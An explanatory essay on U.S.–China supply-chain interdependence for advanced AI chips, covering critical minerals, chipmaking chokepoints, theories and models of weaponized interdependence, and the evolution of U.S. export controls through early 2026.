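# Weaponized interdependence and techno-nationalism in U.S.–China supply chains for advanced dual-use technology

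## The supply chain for advanced AI and the terms used to describe it

The United States and China are rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) and also each other's suppliers. Chinese developers train AI models on chips that American companies design, and American manufacturers rely on metals that Chinese companies refine. Washington began restricting sales of chips to Chinese technology companies in 2018, and Beijing began restricting exports of chipmaking metals in 2023. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of pressure *weaponized interdependence*, which means using control over a hub in an economic network to gather information on others or cut them off. Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, so governments have a security reason to intervene in what companies regard as ordinary trade.

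No country holds the whole supply chain. Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024) traces this to American chip companies that cut costs by separating chip design from manufacturing, and then from assembly and packaging. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) built its business on manufacturing other companies' designs, Samsung of South Korea specialised in memory, and Chinese companies entered through assembly before moving into harder stages. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports that an average chip now directly involves 25 countries.

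### From ore to model

The supply chain for advanced AI starts with metals such as gallium and germanium. Gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, goes into specialised chips for defence electronics, telecommunications and high-performance computers. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a data sheet of the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), reports that China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary production and that the United States has had none since 1987. China is also the leading producer of germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared lenses, but *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) does not give its share of world production because most producers do not publish their output.

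China's share of rare earths, the metals used in the strong permanent magnets in motors and precision machinery, rises with each step of processing. The International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at around 60 per cent of mining, above 90 per cent of refining and almost 95 per cent of magnets. Geology explains little of this. According to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), China was the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, yet its shares of world reserves ranged only from 20 to 52 per cent. Chip plants also need ultra-pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings, for which Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu are leading suppliers.

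Before anyone can manufacture a chip, engineers must lay out its billions of transistors, and they can do so only with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three vendors hold over 85 per cent of that market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German company Siemens. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, report that a design for a current 3-nanometre process must satisfy more than 25,000 manufacturing rules at once. (The "nanometre" figure names a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller means newer.)

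Lithography machines then print the design by projecting light from a master pattern onto a coated silicon wafer. The smallest feature a machine can print follows a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that accounts for refinements of the process. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the most widely used type, use wavelengths of 193 nanometres and up. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML says in its 2025 annual report that it is the only manufacturer of them in the world. Its newest model raises NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula cuts the smallest feature size by 40 per cent. A plant without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV, but this adds steps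 and defects. Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the leading makers of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer.

Fabrication plants, or fabs, repeat this cycle of depositing, printing and etching for every layer, and turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. Companies that run fabs to make other firms' designs are called foundries. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) reports that TSMC took 75 per cent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports 72.5 per cent for TSMC in the previous quarter. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts the share for Taiwan as a whole above 78 per cent.

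Such figures depend heavily on which companies and measures are included. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share to reach only 44 per cent in 2026 in a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Revenue shares also reflect the high price of advanced chips. Physical capacity is spread more evenly. The OECD finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together hold nearly 90 per cent of it, and that the ten largest manufacturers hold about half.

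An AI processor is of little use unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking several memory chips beside the processor. Only three companies sell it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and the American company Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. China's CXMT is not listed in the HBM figures, but over the same year its share of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory from which HBM is built, rose from 4 to 10 per cent.

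Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's CoWoS is the most important method for AI, and TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are large providers of assembly and testing more generally.

This supply chain produces AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia is the central supplier of these chips to other companies, and AMD is its main competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia owns no fabs. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, explains that Nvidia controls the architecture and the software, while TSMC may fabricate the processor, one of the three memory makers supplies the HBM, and contract manufacturers such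 as Taiwan's Hon Hai (Foxconn) assemble the servers. In China, Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips. In May 2026, the Institute of Geoeconomics judged in *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* that these chips still lagged behind Nvidia's H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip by then.

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run the largest global networks of data centres, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have strong positions in China. These companies rent out computing power over the internet, so a customer can use a chip without importing it. Electricity often constrains them, particularly the local grid connections that new sites need.

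Models are the last stage of the supply chain. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford count that Marciniak cites; universities can seldom pay for the computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States mostly sell access to models kept on their own servers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

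### Why some links have so few suppliers

Fixed costs are part of the answer. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and sold 535 machines, or almost €9 million per machine. A newcomer with a tenth of the sales would have to do as much research and recover the cost from a tenth of the customers. Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter advanced chipmaking, plans to make small batches of many different chips, so the Institute of Geoeconomics doubts that it can easily earn back its costs.

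Scale works differently in the gallium market, which is tiny. American imports of the metal were worth about $15 million in 2025. In November of that year, the U.S. government awarded $29.9 million, about twice as much, for a single demonstration plant. Chinese producers have capacity for 1.6 million kilograms a year, while world output is 900,000. Because they could respond to any new competitor by flooding the market with cheap metal, few private investors would fund one without government help.

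Money alone does not buy the know-how that engineers develop through years of adjustment and that no manual fully records. ASML needed almost ten years to bring its newest EUV generation to full specification, and heise online's *Lithography systems* names the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers on which its output depends. A rival would have to reproduce their specialist expertise too. Being able to make an advanced chip also does not guarantee being able to mass-produce it profitably. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Samsung's foundry share slipped nonetheless, and Counterpoint Research still sees better yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, as the key to winning orders. Minerals present a similar problem, as the IEA attributes the cost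 and delay of new projects partly to the lack of an industrial base outside the dominant supplier.

Customers also have good reason not to switch suppliers. Foundries and EDA vendors begin writing the files that describe a new manufacturing process two years before production, and foundries dictate which checking software customers must use. An engineer who changes one tool early in the design has to rerun every later step. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that an error that survives into silicon costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months. They put annual customer retention for core tools above 95 per cent. Cheap inputs can be as hard to replace as expensive ones. When a chemical must meet extreme purity standards, each customer has to test it at length before a fab will accept it. Fabs are also hard to substitute for one another because, as the OECD points out, different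 process technologies are not interchangeable even within the same generation.

### Techno-nationalism and securitisation

Companies built these concentrations for commercial reasons, but governments have come to see them as matters of national strength, an outlook usually called *techno-nationalism*. Robert Reich, an American economist and later labour secretary, brought the term into wide use with "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism", a 1987 essay in *The Atlantic*. American politicians wanted to keep American inventions from Japanese competitors. Reich thought this was a mistake because inventions cross borders anyway, and a country gains more from a workforce that can put them to use.

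Later writers mostly use *techno-nationalism* without reproach, to mean the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological capability, together with the policies that follow from that view. *China's Strategic Response to U.S. Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* (Abdullah, Muhamad and Roslam, 2026) discusses Bu (2024), who applies the term to American export controls and to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip plants in the United States. China's "Made in China 2025" plan, which in 2015 named reliance on imported chips as a major weakness, fits the definition equally well. Abdullah and colleagues prefer *neomercantilism*, a broader term that covers states' efforts to steer trade and industry in general for the sake of national power.

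*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes *securitisation* as a process in which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something that an audience values. If the audience accepts this claim, the government can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so saying that a government has securitised chips does not imply that it is wrong about them.

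Huawei, for example, sold its smartphones as consumer goods and had their processors made abroad, as other phone companies did. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may export only under licence, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to any chip made with U.S. technology. American officials cited espionage and national security. Zhao and Yin (2019), whose work Abdullah and colleagues review, attributed the measures of that period to fear of losing technological dominance. In either case, security officials rather than purchasing managers now decided who could supply a phone's processor.

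### Dependence and vulnerability

A country depends on a supplier if a cutoff would harm it. It is vulnerable if the harm would still be severe after it had adapted as well as it could. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made this distinction in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), where they called the first condition sensitivity. Vulnerability depends on the *outside option*, which is what a country or firm can still do if it refuses a demand and loses access. Market share is a poor guide to the outside option, as a comparison across the supply chain shows.

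| Link | Largest share | Options for a buyer who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Primary gallium | China, 99% (2025) | Stocks, scrap, small output from Japan and Russia |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, almost 95% | The few producers elsewhere |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, over 85% (2025) | Small vendors, none above 5% in a core category |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% (2025) | DUV machines with repeated exposures |
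| Foundry services | TSMC, 75% (third quarter of 2026) | Samsung and Intel; SMIC for less advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 50% (second quarter of 2026) | Samsung and Micron |

Dependence often runs both ways, but one side can be more vulnerable, as Chinese chipmakers are in their trade with ASML. Chinese customers took 33 per cent of the machines that ASML sold in 2025, down from 41 per cent the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Losing those customers would hurt ASML, but it ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of orders and can raise production only gradually, so it could probably sell many of those machines to other buyers. A Chinese fab that lost access to ASML would have to turn to Nikon or Canon in Japan, whose government also restricts such sales, or to less capable Chinese equipment.

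Production figures alone are not enough to judge how vulnerable a country is to an export ban, as gallium shows. American users consumed about 19,000 kilograms in 2025 and held 3,400 in stock, enough for some nine weeks, while Japan and Russia together produced only 9,000. China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025. Schnebele estimates that U.S. imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at a price about 30 per cent higher, even though the stock and production figures implied a shortage. Much of the supply had long come through countries such as Canada and Germany. Neither now produces primary gallium, so the metal they ship must come from scrap, stocks or primary producers elsewhere, of which China is by far the largest. A ban that also closed those routes would be much harder to withstand, because gallium has no effective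 substitute in many defence uses.

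## How dependence becomes leverage, and how leverage is measured

A government can stop its companies' exports, so every country that relies on a foreign supplier also relies on that supplier's government. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of power on this fact in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2024) draws two sources of power from his book. One is dependence, because a buyer with no alternative will concede a great deal to keep its supply. The other is asymmetry, because a threat is weak if the country making it would lose as much as its target. Hirschman advised small countries to limit any one great power's share of their trade. To measure concentration, he devised what is now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each partner's share.

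Keohane and Nye accepted that lopsided dependence gives power to the less dependent side, but they expected globalisation to make dependence more even. They granted that the United States looked like the hub of the world economy "as a first approximation", but thought that other hubs would emerge and new connections would fill the gaps that had made the American one so important. In 2019, Farrell and Newman argued in *International Security* that the most important economic networks had instead become more centralised as they grew, and that governments had learned to use the centre against everyone else.

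### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties because they can reach more partners through them. Many services also become more useful to each user as others join, and companies at the centre learn from the business that passes through them, which attracts still more partners. Economies of scale also favour the largest nodes. Over some years, a few nodes come to hold most of the ties without anyone having planned it.

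These hubs are hard to displace. A bank that leaves a payment network on its own loses its connection to every bank that stays, so even a challenger with a better product has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

Every hub also stands on some country's territory or falls under some country's law. American and other Western companies led the last wave of globalisation, so most hubs grew up in their countries. Control over a hub gives a government more than the power to close its own market or withhold its own goods, because it can also watch or interrupt business between two other countries. Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of using that position:

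- The *panopticon effect* is the power to learn about others from the flows that pass through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone.
- The *chokepoint effect* is the power to deny others access to the network.

Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, Britain was the centre of world trade, finance, insurance and telegraphy. Its planners could see where strategic goods were going, and they drew up schemes to disrupt the economies of Britain's enemies.

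A government can use a hub as leverage only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and if several countries share jurisdiction, they may have to act together. It also needs suitable institutions at home, such as an agency with the legal authority to demand a company's records or order it to drop a customer. European Union privacy laws, for instance, limit the data that internet companies may store, so European governments have less to collect.

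### Why Washington could cut off banks but not internet users

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to instruct one another to make payments. American and European banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that the future Citibank was developing. They chose a site near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, so the banks' alternative had itself become a hub.

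In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and for years Treasury officials secretly used the records to trace terrorist financing. Some Europeans protested when they found out, but the EU came to accept the programme in return for a share of the intelligence.

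SWIFT was used as a chokepoint later, in 2012. That February, a U.S. Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks. The EU banned the service the next month, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran then made restored access one of its main demands in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman doubt that either Washington or Brussels could easily have cut the banks off alone. But in 2018, SWIFT again cut off important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, even though the EU opposed this. The EU's formal jurisdiction over SWIFT's headquarters evidently mattered less than Washington's ability to punish an organisation that needed American banks.

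The internet has hubs too. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. The National Security Agency (NSA) exploited this position without needing the consent of allies. Under its PRISM programme, it could compel American technology companies to hand over records on foreigners, and telecommunications companies such as AT&T helped it copy traffic directly from the network.

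Washington did not use the internet to cut countries off. The Clinton administration had left online commerce largely to self-regulation, so no agency could order internet companies to exclude a foreign country the way the Treasury could direct banks. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American business and spread democracy. They wrote exemptions into the sanctions on Iran to let technology companies support openness there.

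That belief makes the comparison less conclusive. If a government does not want to cut anyone off, its restraint does not show whether it could have. Governments can also create institutions when they want them, as the United States did for surveillance after 2001. Farrell and Newman call their two histories a "plausibility probe", and both concern mainly American power. For chips, Washington could already cut others off through its export-licensing system, as the restrictions on Huawei showed.

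Their theory also fits some links of the AI supply chain better than others. Chip-design software behaves much like a network, since a new tool is of little use until the foundries support it. Gallium doesn't behave like a network, because no buyer benefits from other buyers' choice of supplier. China's power over gallium comes from producing almost all of it, as in Hirschman's account. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), points out that a country can leave a two-sided dependence more easily than a whole network. A new gallium refinery is useful from its first shipment, while a new payment system is nearly worthless until other banks join.

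### Power as the profit a target would lose

None of this says how much a threat is worth. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure it from the target's side. A company will give in to a demand only if compliance costs less than losing access to the dominant country's inputs. Power is therefore the gap between the target's profits with those inputs and its profits without them, after it has found the best substitutes available. For an economy with a single sector, the gap is:

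Power = [β / (1 − β)] × [1 / (1 − ς)] × log[1 − Ω + Ω(1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1))]

The symbols stand for the following:

- Ω is the share of the target's spending on inputs that goes to foreign suppliers.
- ω is the share of that foreign spending that the dominant country controls.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution among foreign suppliers, which measures how readily a buyer can replace one with another.
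- ς is the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign inputs.
- β measures returns to scale. It lies below 1, so doubling all inputs less than doubles output.

The logarithm is natural, and the result is in log points, which for small values are close to percentage losses (0.05 is about 5 per cent).

The formula combines three calculations. A cutoff first raises the effective price of foreign inputs as a group by a factor of (1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)), because the buyer can buy only from the remaining suppliers. The buyer then shifts towards domestic inputs, so its overall costs rise less. Finally, each 1 per cent rise in costs lowers profits by about β/(1 − β) per cent.

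Clayton and colleagues set β at 0.8, σ at 6 and ς at 3 for goods. Suppose that a country buys half of its inputs abroad, so that Ω is 0.5. If the dominant country controls 95 per cent of the foreign supply, a cutoff raises the effective price of foreign inputs by 82 per cent and overall input costs by 24 per cent. With β at 0.8, the loss of profit in log points is four times the rise in costs, or 0.86. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

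| Share of foreign supply controlled | Rise in input costs | Power in log points | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.26 | 23% |
| 85% | 17% | 0.62 | 46% |
| 95% | 24% | 0.86 | 58% |
| 100% | 41% | 1.39 | 75% |

The last row is a limiting case in which no foreign supply remains and the country falls back entirely on domestic inputs.

Leverage therefore grows fastest as a country approaches full control of supply. Raising its share of the foreign supply from 50 to 60 per cent adds less than 0.08 log points, while raising it from 85 to 95 per cent adds 0.24. A little diversification by the buyer thus removes much of the leverage. An alternative supplier with only 5 per cent of the foreign market reduces the dominant country's power from 1.39 to 0.86, a fall of 38 per cent. Hirschman's index would fall by only about 10 per cent, because it measures concentration but not how well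 a buyer could adapt.

The power that the dominant country loses does not pass to its rival. In this example, a supplier with 5 per cent of the foreign market has a power of just 0.02. A country can therefore reduce its exposure to the United States by buying a little from China without becoming seriously exposed to China, and vice versa. Clayton and colleagues see the same logic in "China + 1", the business practice of keeping at least one supplier outside China.

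### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

By this measure, finance was an important source of American power in 2019, while almost all Chinese power came from manufacturing. Clayton and colleagues use trade data to calculate power separately for financial services and for everything else, and weight each by its share of the target's spending. The average country spends only 5 per cent of its input budget on finance, but foreign financial services are hard to replace, so they set σ for finance at 1.78.

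The United States alone supplies on average 22 per cent of the financial services that other countries buy abroad and 9 per cent of their other imports. For China the figures are 5 and 12 per cent. With these averages, the formula gives the United States power of about 0.026 log points over a typical country and China about 0.022. Finance accounts for over two-fifths of the American figure and a tenth of the Chinese one. If American allies, including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, join the threat, their combined power with the United States rises to about 0.18, seven times the figure for the United States alone.

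Russia's case illustrates how a modest fall in a coalition's market share could greatly reduce its power. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own bank-messaging system. One set of trade data suggests that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 93 to 84 per cent. Together with a general fall in Russia's spending on foreign finance, this would have roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. But another dataset shows little change in the share, and Clayton and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive.

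By this measure, among the fourteen countries charted for each power, the United States has the least power over China, and China has the second least over the United States. Both produce most of what they need at home, so cutting off average goods would do limited damage to either. Yet each has found goods that the other struggles to replace.

This is because the calculation puts all goods and non-financial services into one category, so it treats lithography machines, gallium and shoes as equally easy to replace. American imports of gallium are far too small to show up in that category. A version with 45 industries is still too coarse to isolate a particular mineral or machine. The formula itself can handle inputs that are hard to replace. As σ, the elasticity of substitution, approaches 1, control of even a small share gives enormous power, because production cannot continue without the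 missing input. Clayton and colleagues say that finer categories could reveal chokepoints in rare earths and semiconductors, but reliable elasticities and domestic output figures at that level are mostly lacking.

Several other assumptions affect the numbers:

- Prices stay constant. This is reasonable for a small country, but cutting off an economy as large as China's or America's would move world prices.
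- Companies have time to rearrange their purchases among existing suppliers but not to build new industries. The estimates therefore understate the harm in the first weeks, when a fab may still be testing a replacement chemical, and overstate it once new plants open.
- The calculation counts only direct trade. Chinese parts inside Vietnamese exports do not add to China's power, although a buyer may depend on them.
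- The losses are losses of profit, and the fall in national income would be smaller.

Results for 2015 and 2022 are broadly similar, but they are more sensitive to the elasticity for finance. If it were 3 or higher instead of 1.78, most of America's financial power would disappear.

### Asymmetry and negotiation

Clayton and colleagues measure what a target would lose, but not how it could retaliate. Liu and Yang account for retaliation by subtracting one country's dependence from the other's. They measure country A's power over country B as the share of B's imports that comes from A, minus the share of A's imports that comes from B. If B bought 20 per cent of its imports from A, and A bought 5 per cent of its imports from B, A's power over B would be 15 percentage points.

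The comparison uses imports because, in the model, losing a supplier hurts more than losing a customer. A buyer loses the benefit of the goods, while an exporter in a competitive market loses only the small profit it was making on those sales.

On this measure, China had considerable power over the United States between 2000 and 2021, while the United States had little over China. China's power over most of the world also rose. Clayton and colleagues' estimates imply a near-stalemate instead, largely because the two measures count different things. Liu and Yang use data on trade in goods, which leave out finance and other services, and they do not account for what a country produces for itself. They also assign each good to the country that ships it, so a chip that TSMC makes with American equipment adds to Taiwan's power over China, even though Washington may be able to block the sale. Their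 figures therefore miss much of the leverage the United States has in advanced technology.

The measure predicts how governments behave. Liu and Yang matched it with 6.7 million events between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021, extracted by software from news reports. They left out violent and military events and compared each pair of countries with itself over time. When the imbalance in dependence grew by one standard deviation, contacts such as meetings and appeals for aid rose by 0.24 standard deviations the following year. The result held when they controlled for total trade and differences in economic size, and when they excluded every pair that included the United States, China or Russia. One would expect more contact if dependence gives countries something to bargain over, but the data do not show which country got what it wanted.

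Governments also appear to build such power deliberately. Liu and Yang studied close presidential elections that brought a new party to office and abruptly changed a country's foreign relations. When relations with another country deteriorated, that country tended to increase its trade power over the one that had held the election. Liu and Yang also studied the industries favoured by China's tenth Five-Year Plan (2001–2005), where exports rose by 25.7 per cent and China's power rose by 32.1 per cent.

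### Why self-protection fragments trade

A country that expects coercion can prepare for it, and economists call this *anti-coercion policy*. Clayton and colleagues model it with a payment system that works better the more banks use it. Banks in every country can choose between this global system, which the dominant country controls, and a domestic one. Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own banks. The dominant country then tells every foreign bank to meet its demands or lose access.

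A bank agrees as long as

V − T ≥ V°

where V is its profit with access to the global system, T is the cost of the demands, and V° is its outside option, the profit it would make after refusing. The dominant country demands as much as the bank will bear, so T equals V − V° and the bank keeps only V°. All the gains from using the global system end up with the dominant country.

The bank's own government can help only by raising V°. In the model, the government's best policy is to subsidise the domestic system and ban the global one, because the domestic system improves only when local banks use it. Every other government has the same incentive, and none takes into account that leaving makes the global system less useful to the countries that remain, giving them more reason to leave too. In the simplest version of the model, trade in payment services ends completely, the dominant country loses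 all its power, and every country is worse off than if coercion had never been possible.

Under more realistic assumptions, trade shrinks but does not disappear. The model also supports less intervention than many governments plan. In it, anti-coercion protection makes sense only for industries with large economies of scale or strong effects on the rest of the economy. Because leverage falls quickly when a near-monopoly ends, a country can gain most of the available security by diversifying a few critical inputs and leaving the rest of its trade alone.

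The dominant country also has a reason to intervene beforehand, because subsidising exports can discourage other countries from developing alternatives and build up dependence that it can use later. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this could make it worthwhile for China to export manufactured goods cheaply even when it could charge more. China's excess capacity in gallium similarly discourages potential competitors, whether or not anyone intended it to.

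It may also gain by restraining itself. If other governments believe its promise to take only a small, fixed fraction of V, they have less reason to leave, the global system survives, and both sides do better than they would under unlimited coercion. Clayton and colleagues interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund partly as limits that a powerful country accepts because they keep others in its network. The same researchers argue that China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have both used economic threats on a much larger scale than before, and that many countries are reconsidering their dependence as a result.

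This theory includes only one country that can coerce others, so it describes a third country's dealings with Washington or Beijing better than it describes U.S.–China relations. With two such powers, a country leaving one network might join the other, and each power could answer a threat with one of its own. Clayton and colleagues leave that case to future research.

### Overuse, exaggeration and counter-leverage

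Real governments do not always calculate so carefully. Drezner notes that the first Trump administration's measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor intended. Farrell and Newman report that the action against ZTE seems to have prompted China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They expect the greatest danger to American power to come from allies, who are better placed than China or Russia to build alternative hubs.

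Drezner also warns against seeing weaponized interdependence everywhere. Commentators describe almost any economic pressure as a weapon, which draws attention but exaggerates the threat. Russia had uneven success using its gas pipelines to win concessions from its neighbours. Fears that China would exploit its position in medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic proved overblown, and scholars disagree about whether it uses infrastructure loans to trap borrowers. Some markets offer no point of control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers.

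Drezner's judgement on rare earths has held up less well. He concluded that China had weakened its long-run coercive power by withholding exports from Japan during a dispute in 2010. Yet China still does nearly all of the world's rare-earth refining and magnet-making. Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that, at shares that high, any diversification since 2010 has left most of China's leverage in place.

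In 2019, Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about American power and mentioned China as increasingly able to use the same methods. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they date the true beginning of the age of weaponized interdependence to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with Beijing. The United States had used chokepoints for more than two decades without facing comparable pressure, but now had to deal with a rival that held chokepoints of its own. A government in that position must weigh every threat against the likely response. Liu and Yang's subtraction accounts for that response only in broad categories of goods, and Clayton and colleagues' formula omits it.

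## How the United States controls access to AI chips

The United States controls access to AI chips through export licensing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. Exporters must apply for permission to sell controlled items, so the effect of a control depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve or refuse each one.

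### How American law reaches a foreign-made chip

The *foreign direct product rule* extends U.S. export controls to goods made abroad with U.S. technology or equipment. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The chip will never enter the United States, and no American company will own it. The rule still applies to the chip because its designers used software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC's fab runs on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

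The Commerce Control List, a catalogue that describes goods by their technical features, determines whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. It measures AI chips by *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and BIS uses the length that gives the highest TPP. If the Shanghai chip performs 700 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its TPP is 5,600. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted category, 3A090.a. A chip with a lower TPP can also fall into this category if its TPP is high for its area, because a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips to match a large one.

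TSMC cannot rely on the designer's figures alone. Under a January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a unless the designer has a trusted status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. For example, a packaging company can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Shanghai chip meets none of these conditions, so TSMC needs a licence to send it to China. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial, and TSMC refuses the shipment.

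Even the sale of a much weaker chip might be blocked. If the customer were Huawei, the Entity List would require a licence for almost any item, and a special version of the foreign direct product rule covers chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei. End-use rules also cover the buyer's intended use. For example, a seller needs a licence if it knows its product will go into a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

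TSMC obeys U.S. rules for the same reason SWIFT did. TSMC depends on American suppliers to make its chips, and losing them would hurt it far more than losing one customer.

### From Huawei to the H200

BIS built this system in stages, often after companies had found a way around the existing rules. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC could still make Huawei's phone processors. A foreign-made product usually escaped the controls if controlled American content made up no more than 25 per cent of its value (the *de minimis threshold*), and TSMC's chips stayed below that level. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so the controls now covered chips made for Huawei with American tools, even if the chips contained no American parts.

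In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went from restricting exports to individual companies to restricting exports to China as a whole. The new rules covered powerful AI chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, as well as the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS stopped using data-exchange speed as a test and judged chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and their TPP per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 kept it just outside the new limits.

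The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out in January 2025. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and quantity limits for most other countries. It also created a control on the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

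The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped the trade. Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That summer, the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government. The H200's TPP is 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's.

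A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In return, exporters had to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
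- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

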